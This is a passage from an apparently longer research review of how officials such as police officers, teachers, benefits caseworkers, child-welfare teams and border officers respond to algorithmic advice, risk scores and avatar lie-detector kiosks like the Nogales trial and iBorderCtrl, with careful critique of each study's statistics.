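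The effect on what officers did is harder to establish. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27% higher odds of following the recommendation (p = 0.045). On that estimate, the 0.38-point difference in trust would raise the odds by only about 10%. An officer who ignored the system altogether would still have driven to the motorway and so would have appeared to follow the matching advice. Distinguishing agreement from influence requires a comparison with officers who chose without any recommendation. The researchers had such a group but left it out of their analysis because it could not test their registered hypotheses.

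Being suspicious of advice that contradicts one's experience is also sensible if that experience is reliable. The survey had no correct location, so it cannot show whether the officers discounted the contradictory advice too much. Selten and colleagues draw a practical conclusion that doesn't depend on this. Officers may well catch a system's mistakes that go against their instincts, but are unlikely to catch those that agree with them. If both the officers and the system's training data overestimate crime in the same neighbourhood, the officers' review will do little to correct the system.

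### Marks that are too harsh or too lenient

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a task with a right answer, so they could measure mistakes as well as agreement. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grader had.

The mark of 5 was always wrong, and the screen made this easy to see by listing which of the pupil's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Teachers then gave their own mark. The fairness gap is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it would have a gap of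 0.

| Error in the original mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 22%. This is their estimated increase of 0.30 marks divided by the gap when the mark was attributed to a colleague. The plain averages differ by only 0.20 marks, or 14%, because they don't adjust for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. By either measure, the AI label lowers the pupil's mark by less than a third of a mark out of ten.

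The label had no detectable effect for lenient marks. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone does not show that the direction of the error matters. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, they found that the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

A much larger effect appears under both labels. Although the answers had already been checked for them, teachers gave final marks that were, on average, about half as far from the fair mark as the harsh 5 was, and more than half as far as the lenient mark was. The mark already on the page probably kept them from correcting it fully. No teacher marked the exercise from scratch, so some of the gap may have other causes. Several teachers commented that they take a pupil's illness or family circumstances into account,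 which could explain some generosity towards a pupil with one right answer.

The explanation for the harsh marks is less certain than the result. After marking, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability. They argue that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, so teachers left its mark unchanged. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers may also have adjusted their ratings to fit the mark they had just given.

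The ratings also fit poorly with the headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Teachers rated the AI grader lower than the colleague, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI mark work at all. Yet they corrected its harsh marks less than the colleague's, so they clearly relied on it without trusting it much.

The label had its largest effects on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had almost no effect on older teachers or those less confident with technology. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap. If the pattern is real, an agency that chose its most technically confident staff to check a system would be choosing the people least likely to correct its harsh mistakes.

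### Benefits staff with an AI assistant

The Dutch and Greek papers report no results for people who decided without any advice. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included such a group, with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food assistance and other benefits, but government staff decide the claims.

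Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had selected correct and incorrect suggestions in advance and had experts check them, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%.

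| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its incorrect suggestions made them less accurate. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had incorrect suggestions, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it to about 20%, roughly the same as guessing.

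Incorrect suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of caseworkers answered correctly without help. Accuracy on these questions fell by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have accepted the chatbot's answer when they would have been right on their own. Only four questions were easy, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but it is the clearest evidence of over-reliance in any of the experiments with public service staff.

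The same caseworkers also relied too little on good advice. On hard questions, those with a chatbot that was always right scored 65%, when copying it would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and suggest that caseworkers did not trust the chatbot enough. More fundamentally, caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. Caseworkers reported following it about 70% of the time, and agreement did not vary significantly with its quality.

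Telling such staff to trust the chatbot more, or less, would therefore replace one kind of error with the other. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found a related problem among radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they already knew.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Stanford researchers Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with eight unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado, who have the power to decide cases. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The AI suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to, but it did not recommend a decision.

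The adjudicators worked on real past claims, with the AI in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called it useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had involved the AI showed no clear preference for those that had. The only clear overall change was that adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the AI, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8.

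In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The participants may have been unusually skilled, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog or knew that someone would review their work. An agency that compared the AI only with its old files would have credited the software with improvements that its staff could make unaided.

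Two adjudicators found that the AI often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers clearly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. Their work without it was weaker than their colleagues', so the AI may make the treatment of claimants more consistent, though results from two people are very weak evidence for this.

All eight adjudicators thought it important to edit the drafts, which suggests that they did not simply accept them. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot measure over-reliance. Deference would also be harder to notice here than with a risk score. If an adjudicator accepts a list of questions that omits the worker's safety complaint, the complaint may never be explored, and the file will contain nothing to overrule.

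### Why the answers differ

Much of the conflict arises because the two teams made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether a machine's advice influenced participants more than a person's, while Gosciak and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's advice influenced caseworkers at all. The caseworkers might have followed a supervisor's wrong answers just as readily, which would mean that they relied far too much on advice but did not defer especially to machines. An agency choosing between software and human advisers needs the first comparison, but a border agency that adds a score where officers previously had none needs the second. The border agency should not be reassured by a finding of "no automation bias" from the first.

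The evidence people can easily check also matters. In the school-board task, the written assessment appeared in the same table as the score, and few people followed the score when the two conflicted. The students in the flight simulator had to turn their attention from another task to check a gauge, and the caseworkers had only their memory to rely on. This fits the attention account, although the caseworkers' problem was partly a lack of knowledge, which more attention would not fix.

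How accurate a system must be before it helps also depends on how well people do without it. On the questions for which Gosciak and colleagues had incorrect suggestions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points and an incorrect one lowered it by 18, so a chatbot would improve accuracy if it was right more than about a third of the time. The flight aid had to be right about four times in five to help, because students who checked their gauges seldom needed it. A border officer who has the traveller's documents is closer to the students' position, so a score of mediocre accuracy could easily make her decisions worse.

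But visible evidence is not enough. The Greek teachers had the correct answers marked on the screen and still left much of the error uncorrected. The form of the decision may partly explain this. A teacher can move a mark from 5 to 6 or 7 and feel that she has corrected it, whereas a school board must choose one of three people, so a label's small effect can show up in a mark and disappear in the board's choice. Similarly, an officer who decides how long to question a flagged traveller has more room to defer partly to the flag than one who can only admit or refuse the traveller.

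Whether an error is harsh or lenient also matters, but less predictably. Teachers let harsh marks stand more often when told a machine had given them, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that severity may look like competence. Yet the low scores in the school-board task were also harsh, since they threatened someone's job, and people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the consultants. Wrongly flagging a traveller at a border is a harsh error too. The Greek result gives some reason to expect officers to correct a system's false flag less often than a colleague's unfounded suspicion, but the Dutch results give reason to doubt this.

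Experience with the system could matter more than all of these differences. Both Dutch teams point out that researchers have found automation bias mainly in fields such as aviation, where people use reliable automation every day. The civil servants and police officers encountered an unfamiliar system in a short survey, while the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had good reason to trust their warning display. If people defer more to systems that have proved reliable, officers might question a new system's flags in its first month and stop doing so after a year in which the flags were seldom wrong.

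## Field trials of avatar interviewers

Field trials since 2011 have shown little about how people respond to avatar interviewers or what officials do with the avatars' scores. A trial at a working border post could show both, because the avatar and the official deal with the same traveller, but the developers mostly wanted to find out whether their systems would run. The best public evidence about officials is a few pages of observers' notes from Arizona.

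### The kiosk at Nogales

Nunamaker and colleagues had six weeks to prepare for the Nogales trial, and money and space for only one kiosk. They therefore examined whether an automated interview could work in a busy permit office, and left the accuracy of the kiosk's flags to later studies. The kiosk interviewed 258 applicants, 134 in the winter of 2011–12 and 124 in August 2012. It stood in an officer's private office because a waiting room would have been too noisy for the voice sensor, and other people there could have overheard the answers.

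Applicants could decline to use the kiosk, but none did in the winter test. This is weak evidence that they liked it, since people who need an officer's approval may hesitate to refuse. Their comments ranged from "cool" to "creepy". One man wanted the avatar to be sterner, and one woman worried that it was a lie detector. The team gave the avatar a shirt and tie for August and reported that formal dress improved perceptions of it. It provided no ratings to support this, and by then it had also added Spanish and improved the speech recognition.

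In the winter test, the kiosk rated 66% of answers green, 31% orange and 3% red. Officers found four risk levels too many, so the team cut them to three, and in the August test the kiosk rated 61% of answers green, 35% yellow and 4% red. That is about five flagged answers per applicant in both tests. The designers meant to flag only very large departures from a person's normal voice, but a third of a person's answers can hardly all be that far from normal.

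Most of these flagged answers must have been truthful. The applicants had already passed checks against criminal, customs and immigration databases, and officers rejected few of them at interview. The kiosk flagged 34 answers in every 100. If one of those 100 was a lie and the kiosk caught it, the other 33 flags would have been false alarms.

The ratings did not differ significantly between American and Mexican citizens, or between interviews in English and Spanish. Nunamaker and colleagues took this as a sign that the kiosk was unbiased. But a kiosk that flagged answers at random would pass the same test, because it would flag every group equally often. The personal baseline may also have made the groups' ratings more alike. If the software compared each answer with the same person's other answers, it would tend to flag a similar share of each person's answers. To check for bias, the team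 would have had to know which answers were false.

### What the officers did with the flags

Officers decided every application themselves, and Nunamaker and colleagues report that the kiosk's output played no part in their decisions in August. The trials therefore cannot show whether officers would have deferred to the kiosk if its ratings had counted.

According to the field notes, officers did not consistently open the tablet in the winter, and some did not know that it had anything to do with the kiosk. By August, they still had no formal training, and some had to ask again after a few days how to switch the tablet on. One officer did not know that the software could flag an answer for different reasons. Another thought that "voice quality", one of the measures on the screen, meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer.

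Officers who understood the display might still have found it of little use. The observers noted that officers trained to watch for behavioural signs might ignore an analysis of the voice. In one August interview, the kiosk flagged 16 of the 21 answers. The officer had to tap each flagged answer separately, and there were so many that she could not tell from the flags where to begin.

Some officers sent applicants to the kiosk only after interviewing them in person, so it duplicated their work. This order keeps the colours from shaping the officer's first impression, but there is no sign that officers chose it for that reason. Only the officer who had the kiosk in her room really used it, and her colleagues were reluctant to bring their applicants there. Some seemed to regard it as an academic experiment rather than a tool for their job.

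Many of these officers had hardly looked at the advice, so it would be a mistake to call this algorithm aversion. There were so many flags that ignoring them was probably harmless. The notes are limited because the developers' own team summarised them and did not count how many officers behaved in each way. But the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little officers used its machine.

The answers on the tablet were not always accurate either. The kiosk sometimes recorded "yes" as "no", and it could record a remark such as "That's a good question" as an answer. One woman realised she had answered wrongly but could not go back. An officer who relied on the tablet's record could therefore have confronted an applicant with an admission she never made. Officers often told applicants how to respond, which may have prevented some of these mistakes but could also have affected the voices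 the kiosk was measuring.

Later trials left much less evidence. Neither the University of Arizona's trial at Bucharest airport nor a test by Canada's border agency seems to have produced a public account of officers' behaviour comparable to the Nogales notes. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also mention a 2011 trial in which the UK Border Agency used facial and thermal analysis at the immigration desk, and say that little is known about how such pilots turned out.

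In a British trial without an avatar, the Department for Work and Pensions tested a commercial voice analyser for three years, spent £2.4 million and concluded that it was not useful. The kiosk at Nogales, Arizona, measured the voice differently, so it would not necessarily have failed too. But the department could reach its conclusion only because it checked whether the analyser helped, and nobody did this at Nogales.

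### An avatar that was meant to adapt

iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with €4.5 million of EU money, took its deception detector from an older system called Silent Talker. In each frame of video, one set of neural networks finds the face and eyes, and another set works out their state. The software then summarises how these states change over each second. This produces the 38 features mentioned in the opening section, which cover the eyes, the face, the angle of the head and a few other things, and a final network turns them into the deception score.

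The network detects combinations of movements that were more common among liars in its training data. Its designers do not claim that any single movement identifies a liar. O'Shea and colleagues present this approach as a strength because the system does not depend on a psychologist being right about a particular gesture.

*Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) finds inconclusive the critics' objection that experts disagree about whether faces reveal lies at all, since a system that reliably separated lies from truth would be useful even if nobody agreed why it worked. This seems right, but it makes the accuracy test much more important. Without an accepted theory, the only reason to expect the detector to work at a border is that it worked on people in similar conditions.

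The planned avatar was to change its attitude from one question to the next and use subtle non-verbal cues to draw richer responses from the traveller. Its uniform was meant to convey authority. Eurasia Review's *EU Set To Test AI Guards To Protect External Borders* also describes questions adapted to the individual applicant. *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's final summary on the EU research database CORDIS, mentions only an avatar that can match the traveller's gender and language, so the version with a changing attitude may never have reached a border.

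### The accuracy test

O'Shea and colleagues tested the detector on 32 people, each of whom packed a suitcase for a holiday. The 15 truth-tellers packed harmless things and answered as themselves. The 17 liars learned a false identity, a short life history and the details of an invented relative, and an assistant hid a forbidden item in a perfume box in each liar's case. Everyone then answered the same 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?", which were spoken in a synthetic voice alongside a still picture of the avatar. A hidden operator decided when to move on to the next question.

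The table breaks down the nine test runs behind the published accuracy. For each run, the researchers picked a truth-teller and a liar at random and trained the network on the other 30 people.

| Run | Truth-teller | Correct | Liar | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 100% | Man | 57% |
| 2 | Man | 50% | Woman | 36% |
| 3 | Man | 50% | Woman | 100% |
| 4 | Man | 90% | Woman | 100% |
| 5 | Man | 100% | Man | 10% |
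| 6 | Man | 72% | Man | 100% |
| 7 | Man | 100% | Woman | 100% |
| 8 | Woman | 38% | Woman | 100% |
| 9 | Man | 80% | Man | 60% |
| Average | | 75.55% | | 73.66% |

A percentage for one person must be a share of that person's answers or moments of video, so the averages are not strictly the share of people the detector classified correctly. If a person counts as correctly classified when the detector got more than half of their material right, it was right about seven of the nine liars and six of the nine truth-tellers. These results are close to the published figures, which are based on only nine people in each group.

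The standard error, which measures how much an average might vary between samples, is about 11 points for the liars and 8 for the truth-tellers. The 95% confidence interval for the liars runs from about 47% to 100%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Combining the two groups gives an average of about 75% and an interval from roughly 61% to 89%, which excludes 50%. The detector therefore probably picked up some difference between the groups in this experiment, though the researchers never reported the test against chance needed for their hypothesis.

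The network may have learned what people look like when they recall a script, rather than when they lie, because all the liars were reciting a memorised identity and none of the truth-tellers were. A smuggler travelling under his own name would answer most of the questions from ordinary memory. The researchers also adjusted the cut-offs between "truthful" and "deceptive" by hand using data from the same experiment, which could have made the detector seem more accurate than it was.

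The network may also have learned to classify women as deceptive more readily than men. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that gender was one of the 38 inputs. Seven of the 10 women in the experiment lied, compared with 10 of the 22 men, so the network could have gained some accuracy from this bias. The results are consistent with that. Average accuracy was 87% in the five runs with a lying woman and 57% in the four with a lying man, while the only truthful woman had the lowest score of any truth-teller. Nine runs are far too few to confirm the bias, but a detector that had it would wrongly flag honest women at a border more often than honest men.

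The figure of about 96% came from a cross-validation test that trained and tested the network on different moments from the same people's interviews. If nearly all of one man's training samples are labelled "deceptive", the network can label his other samples correctly by recognising his face or his way of blinking, without having learned any signs of lying.

The one-second samples were probably also near-copies of one another. There were 86,586 in all, or about 2,700 per person. Without overlap, that would be 45 minutes of video per person, far too long for 13 short questions. The researchers describe a sliding window, so consecutive samples probably shared most of their frames. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that this test includes prior knowledge of the people being classified. A border system has to classify people it was not trained on, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

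Minkin and Brandner argue that even an accurate estimate of about 75% would not justify using the detector, because a support system should do better than the experts it supports. They cite a study in which trained parole officers detected lies with 76.7% accuracy. The comparison is weak because the officers judged different lies under different conditions, and the research on police officers discussed earlier found no clear advantage over other people. The standard also seems too strict. A detector that is less accurate than the official can still help if it makes different mistakes, provided she weighs its score instead of deferring to it. Minkin and Brandner worry that the apparent authority of an automated result would lead her to defer.

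### The pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia

The pilots could have shown whether guards deferred to the system. SecurityBrief UK's *EU to roll out digital lie detectors at border security checkpoints* (2018) described a plan to let guards get used to the system in laboratory sessions before realistic tests began. This was an improvement on Nogales, where officers had no formal training. CORDIS reports that officers from all three countries evaluated the system at the beginning and end of the pilots and gave "constructive input", and that the work "validated the basic concept". CORDIS gives no figures on how often guards looked at a score, agreed with it or overruled it.

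Answering for the European Commission in *Parliamentary question*, Johansson (2020) wrote that detailed results were not yet available and that the project would publish research reports later that year. In 2024, Minkin and Brandner wrote that the results of the real-life tests had still not been made public. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) describes a project document showing that the project's leaders presented their results to Frontex, the EU border agency, in Warsaw. A member of the European Parliament had unredacted the document while suing for access. Frontex has therefore apparently seen findings that outside researchers cannot check.

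One result became public. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* reports that a journalist took the avatar interview before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered every question honestly. The system judged four of her 16 answers false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. The Hungarian officer told her that the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out.

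Her result is in line with the laboratory figures, so the pilot could have produced it without malfunctioning. If the detector wrongly flags a quarter of truthful answers, an honest person who answers 16 questions can expect four flags. If the mistakes were independent, only about one honest traveller in 100 would get no flags, and about 60% would get four or more. But the mistakes cluster, since in the laboratory the detector was right about everything for some people and wrong most of the time for others.

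The officer's decision is harder to interpret. He may have found the score unconvincing or known that this was only a trial. One case cannot show which response was typical. The journalist learned her score only by making a request under privacy law, and The Intercept notes that travellers would usually not find out whether the test had counted against them. Few could therefore tell a guard that the machine was wrong.

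### Consistency, workload and languages

The developers of both systems argue that a machine treats everyone alike. Nunamaker and colleagues point out that the kiosk does not get tired, and O'Shea and colleagues say that human observers do and that their opinions differ. But at Nogales, applicants who were asked the same question in the same words did not all get the same interview. One Mexican applicant asked whether the United States counted as a foreign country, and the kiosk could not answer. An officer could have explained, though her explanation might have varied a little between applicants.

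A machine can also repeat the same mistake with every member of a group. In *Programming the machine*, Hall and Clapton (2021) object that iBorderCtrl's designers built the detector from a small sample of mostly European men and assumed that people everywhere show deception in the same way. Hall and Clapton are especially concerned about LGBT travellers and asylum seekers. An asylum seeker may have to describe the violence she fled to prove her claim, and an official who wrongly concludes that she is lying could send her back to danger. Neither developer has published data showing how its detector performs on these groups.

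The argument about workload is stronger in principle. An officer at Nogales interviewed about eight to ten applicants a day, for roughly 20 minutes each, and demand for permits was growing quickly. Nunamaker and colleagues hoped that one officer could oversee four to eight kiosks, which would process low-risk applicants and refer the rest, but they never tested this. A third of all answers were flagged, so almost every applicant would have needed a referral unless a few people accounted for most of the flags. The officer would also still have had to handle the documents, fingerprints and photographs.

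To save much time, the kiosk would have to flag far fewer people, and officers would have to let the others through without interviewing them. *EU project iBorderCtrl* describes a similar plan, in which travellers the system classed as harmless would pass quickly through automatic gates and those it classed as risky would go to a manual check. A human check can correct false flags and catch liars the system has missed. Officials who review only flagged travellers can do only the first, so part of the time saved comes from giving up the second.

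The clearest improvement in the Nogales trial was in language access. In the winter, many applicants could not use the kiosk because they spoke only Spanish. When the team added Spanish for August, 47% of applicants chose it. But this mostly removed a barrier that the English-only kiosk had created, and the trial did not compare the Spanish kiosk with a Spanish-speaking officer. The benefit would be greater at a crossing where travellers speak languages that none of the staff know, provided the agency could check that the questions and the detector worked equally well in each language.

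### AI interviews for US government jobs

A newer use of automated interviewers does not involve lie detection. In early September 2026, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that AI agents would begin interviewing some applicants to Tech Force within days, as a trial. Tech Force recruits technology specialists from the private sector for two-year government posts. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that the programme had taken on about 500 engineers by mid-November, though that number does not show how many of them the agent interviewed.

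The agent asks every applicant standardised questions, then records and summarises the answers for hiring managers to evaluate later. It runs on a platform from CodeSignal, which offers voice and text versions as well as virtual interviewers, so applicants may not see a face. Federal News Network (2026) reported in March that Tech Force already had a technical test, a résumé review and a screening interview, so the agent may only be taking over the screening interview.

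A week earlier, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had urged departments to use more AI in hiring, arguing mainly that it would speed up the process. OPM's *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* says that hiring takes 87 days on average, and that staff avoid AI because they would take the blame for misusing it while others enjoyed the benefits. An agent can interview many people at once and at any hour, so it could plausibly shorten the wait for an interview. The time saved would depend on how much of the 87 days applicants spend waiting for other steps.

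OPM's rules leave the decision with a human official. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) does not list AI-conducted interviews among the common uses it assesses, but it does cover AI summaries and scores of candidates. An agency can generally treat these as lower-risk if an official reviews the underlying record and would reach the same result from it. If officials only approve the AI's output, the use counts as "high-impact", and the agency must test the tool before deployment, assess its effects and monitor it for harm, unless it obtains a waiver.

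Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that a tool can strongly influence a decision and still escape these safeguards. He argued that a recommendation about a candidate will probably affect who gets the job, even if an official makes the final choice. Kupor answers that agencies must look at what actually justified the decision, rather than at whether a person signed it. The disagreement is largely about whether officials will review recommendations independently, and the experiments with caseworkers and teachers give some reason to doubt that they will.

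For an interview, the underlying record is the recording or its transcript. Listening to all of it takes a manager about as long as asking the questions would have, although she can choose when to do it. Reading the summary is much faster, but she cannot tell from it what the agent left out. An applicant might explain a gap in her employment in two sentences that the summary omits, and the manager would then reject the applicant without having overruled anything.

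Kupor provides one way to look for this. Each hiring action must remain open to audit, and the agency should treat its use of the AI as high-impact when an official rejects someone for reasons that merely restate the AI's, without checking them against the application. An auditor could compare managers' written reasons with the agent's summaries, and check the recordings for details a careful listener would have mentioned.

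## How officials use risk scores in their daily work

The evidence in this section is about how officials treat recommendations, not how people respond to avatars, because none of the systems has a face or a voice. The officials worked in child protection and employment services, and most of the cases were real. In those cases, a caseworker who dismissed a score might leave a child without a visit or a jobseeker without help.

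### Explaining a score away

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to review reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports. The county showed randomly chosen teams a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. Children with scores below 9 had a less than 5% chance of being removed, compared with 35% for those with a score of 20.

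The teams discussed the family's history and the new report and came to a provisional decision before they looked up the score. The county had told them to take the score into account, and they generally did, unlike the officers at Nogales who left the tablet unopened.

Caseworkers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. If the score matched their decision, they said it made sense and moved on to the next report. They disregarded scores in the middle, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". They had to either investigate a report or close it, and a middling score favoured neither. A 12 should still have been informative to a team that had expected a 19. The screen also showed how many children with each score were likely to be removed from home, which would have explained what a 12 meant, but the teams discussed only the score.

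When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the score. They argued that the software relied too heavily on the past, so a badly injured child from a family with no history would get a low score. They suspected that it gave too much weight to certain risks, such as a parent's drinking. They also pointed to information it could not have, such as the arrival of a new step-parent in the home. They closed reports with scores as high as 19 for reasons like these.

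Some of these objections were sound, since the software used no information from the new report. Others were guesses, such as when caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the software did not use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's decision, even though the same faults could have made that score wrong. Like the Dutch police officers who trusted advice more when it fitted their expectations, these caseworkers would have struggled to catch errors that they and the software both made.

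The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team passed the new concerns to colleagues who were already assessing the child.

Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. However, the estimate is so imprecise that the odds of an investigation could still have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Scores and decisions could also have been associated without the scores influencing anyone, if caseworkers had independently judged high-scoring families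 to be risky. The lack of an association may be partly because the software predicted removal over two years, while the team had to decide whether a particular report justified a visit.

The study did not follow the children, so it cannot show whether the caseworkers were right to keep their decisions. It also covers only one county soon after it adopted the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. They may also have resisted the score partly because they saw it only after they had decided. Viewers of *Golden Balls* gave a flag less weight when they saw it after the clip.

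### What practitioners say about their own use

Interviews give a more favourable picture of how officials combine a score with their own judgement. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in the United States and the United Kingdom. She coined the word "artificing" for using a tool together with one's own intuition and expertise. Nine described doing this, five described ignoring the tool and one described deferring to it. Some fell into more than one group, and five of the 13 were not yet using the tool and could only say what they expected to do.

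One practitioner who combined the score with her own judgement said that a score of 20 on a case she had meant to close would make her go back through it, though it might not change her mind. Snow found that practitioners who combined the two tended to know what data the tool used and admit that their judgement could be biased. Those who ignored the tool often misunderstood it. Some thought it could not use written case notes, although both AI tools in the study did. Better training might therefore help, but practitioners who used a tool more would also have come to understand it better through use. Snow found that people with the same training sometimes understood the same tool very differently.

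Seven of the nine practitioners who were willing to combine the tool with their own judgement still showed signs of bias when Snow gave them imaginary cases. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk, but the practitioner's team had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several said they would be more cautious because of that mistake. Snow regards this as bias from a vivid memory, but acknowledges that the mistake could also be a rational reason to trust the tool less.

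The one practitioner who deferred had first said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described an imaginary case in which the practitioner had met a child and had no worries, but the tool showed five flags. The practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Her response resembles that of the pilots who shut down an engine because of a message they later called insufficient, although she was only saying what she would do.

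Snow suggests that the practitioner may have been risk-averse. A needless investigation usually does less damage than missing an abused child, so a cautious person might act on any warning, whatever its source. The evidence of deference would be clearer if a low score had led a practitioner to drop a case that worried her. Snow found no example of this, and both changed decisions in Douglas County followed high scores. Similarly, a border officer who questions a flagged traveller may only be cautious, but one who suspects a traveller and still admits them because every answer is green is trusting the machine over her own judgement.

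### A forecast that became a target

Employment caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg received forecasts of how long jobseekers would take to find work, but no recommendations. Arni and Körtner (2026) report in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* on an experiment from 2013 and 2014 with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 newly registered jobseekers. After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded her impressions of the jobseeker and estimated how many days he would take to find work. The software made its own estimate from administrative data and her impressions, and showed it to her in a random half of cases. The agency wanted caseworkers to give more help to people predicted to be unemployed for a long time.

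Instead, they gave more attention to people with short predictions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much seeing the forecast changed each outcome. The figures are this report's own calculations from the published estimates.

| Predicted unemployment | Second meeting within 30 days | Found work within 3 months | Found work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
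| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The effect on second meetings and on work within three months was clearly larger for short predictions than for medium ones. The differences at 12 months could be due to chance. Caseworkers did not detectably change the number of applications they required, the penalties they imposed or the programmes they assigned.

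Caseworkers' beliefs changed less clearly than their behaviour. About three months later, caseworkers gave a new estimate in 37% of cases. On average, those who had seen the forecast had lowered their estimate by about eight days more than those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. By then, caseworkers had learned a good deal from dealing with the jobseeker, which may have hidden an earlier effect of the forecast.

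Arni and Körtner explain the extra meetings by fear of blame. Supervisors monitored how quickly people found work and discussed the results with caseworkers. When someone stays unemployed for months, a caseworker can usually say that the case was difficult, but a forecast of 60 days makes this harder to believe. In their model, the supervisor tolerates a duration of κ times the predicted duration *p*. The caseworker expects a duration of *b* without extra help, and effort *e* shortens it by that fraction. She avoids blame if *b*(1 − *e*) is no more than κ*p*, so the least effort she needs is:

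*e* = 1 − κ*p*/*b*

Suppose that κ is 1 and she expects a search to take 100 days. If the forecast is 80 days, she has to shorten the search by 20%, and if it is 60 days, by 40%. If the forecast is 120 days, she needs no extra effort. If she expects 300 days and the forecast is 60, she would need an 80% reduction. In a fuller version of the model, where luck also affects the duration, extra effort would hardly reduce her risk of blame in that case. Effort should therefore increase most when her estimate and the software's forecast are both short. The data fit this, since seeing the forecast raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points when both estimates were 90 days or less.

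Without a forecast, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work soon, so a general preference for easy cases would not explain the result. But the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the forecasts, so the role of blame is an inference. A caseworker might also take a short forecast as a sign that a little encouragement would be enough. Hiding some forecasts from supervisors would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

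The forecasts were almost no use, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Arni and Körtner count about 60% of the forecasts as helpful because they differed from the caseworker's estimate in the direction of the true duration. But a typical duration picked at random would probably pass this test more than half the time, because both it and the true duration would tend to be above a caseworker's lowest estimates and below her highest ones.

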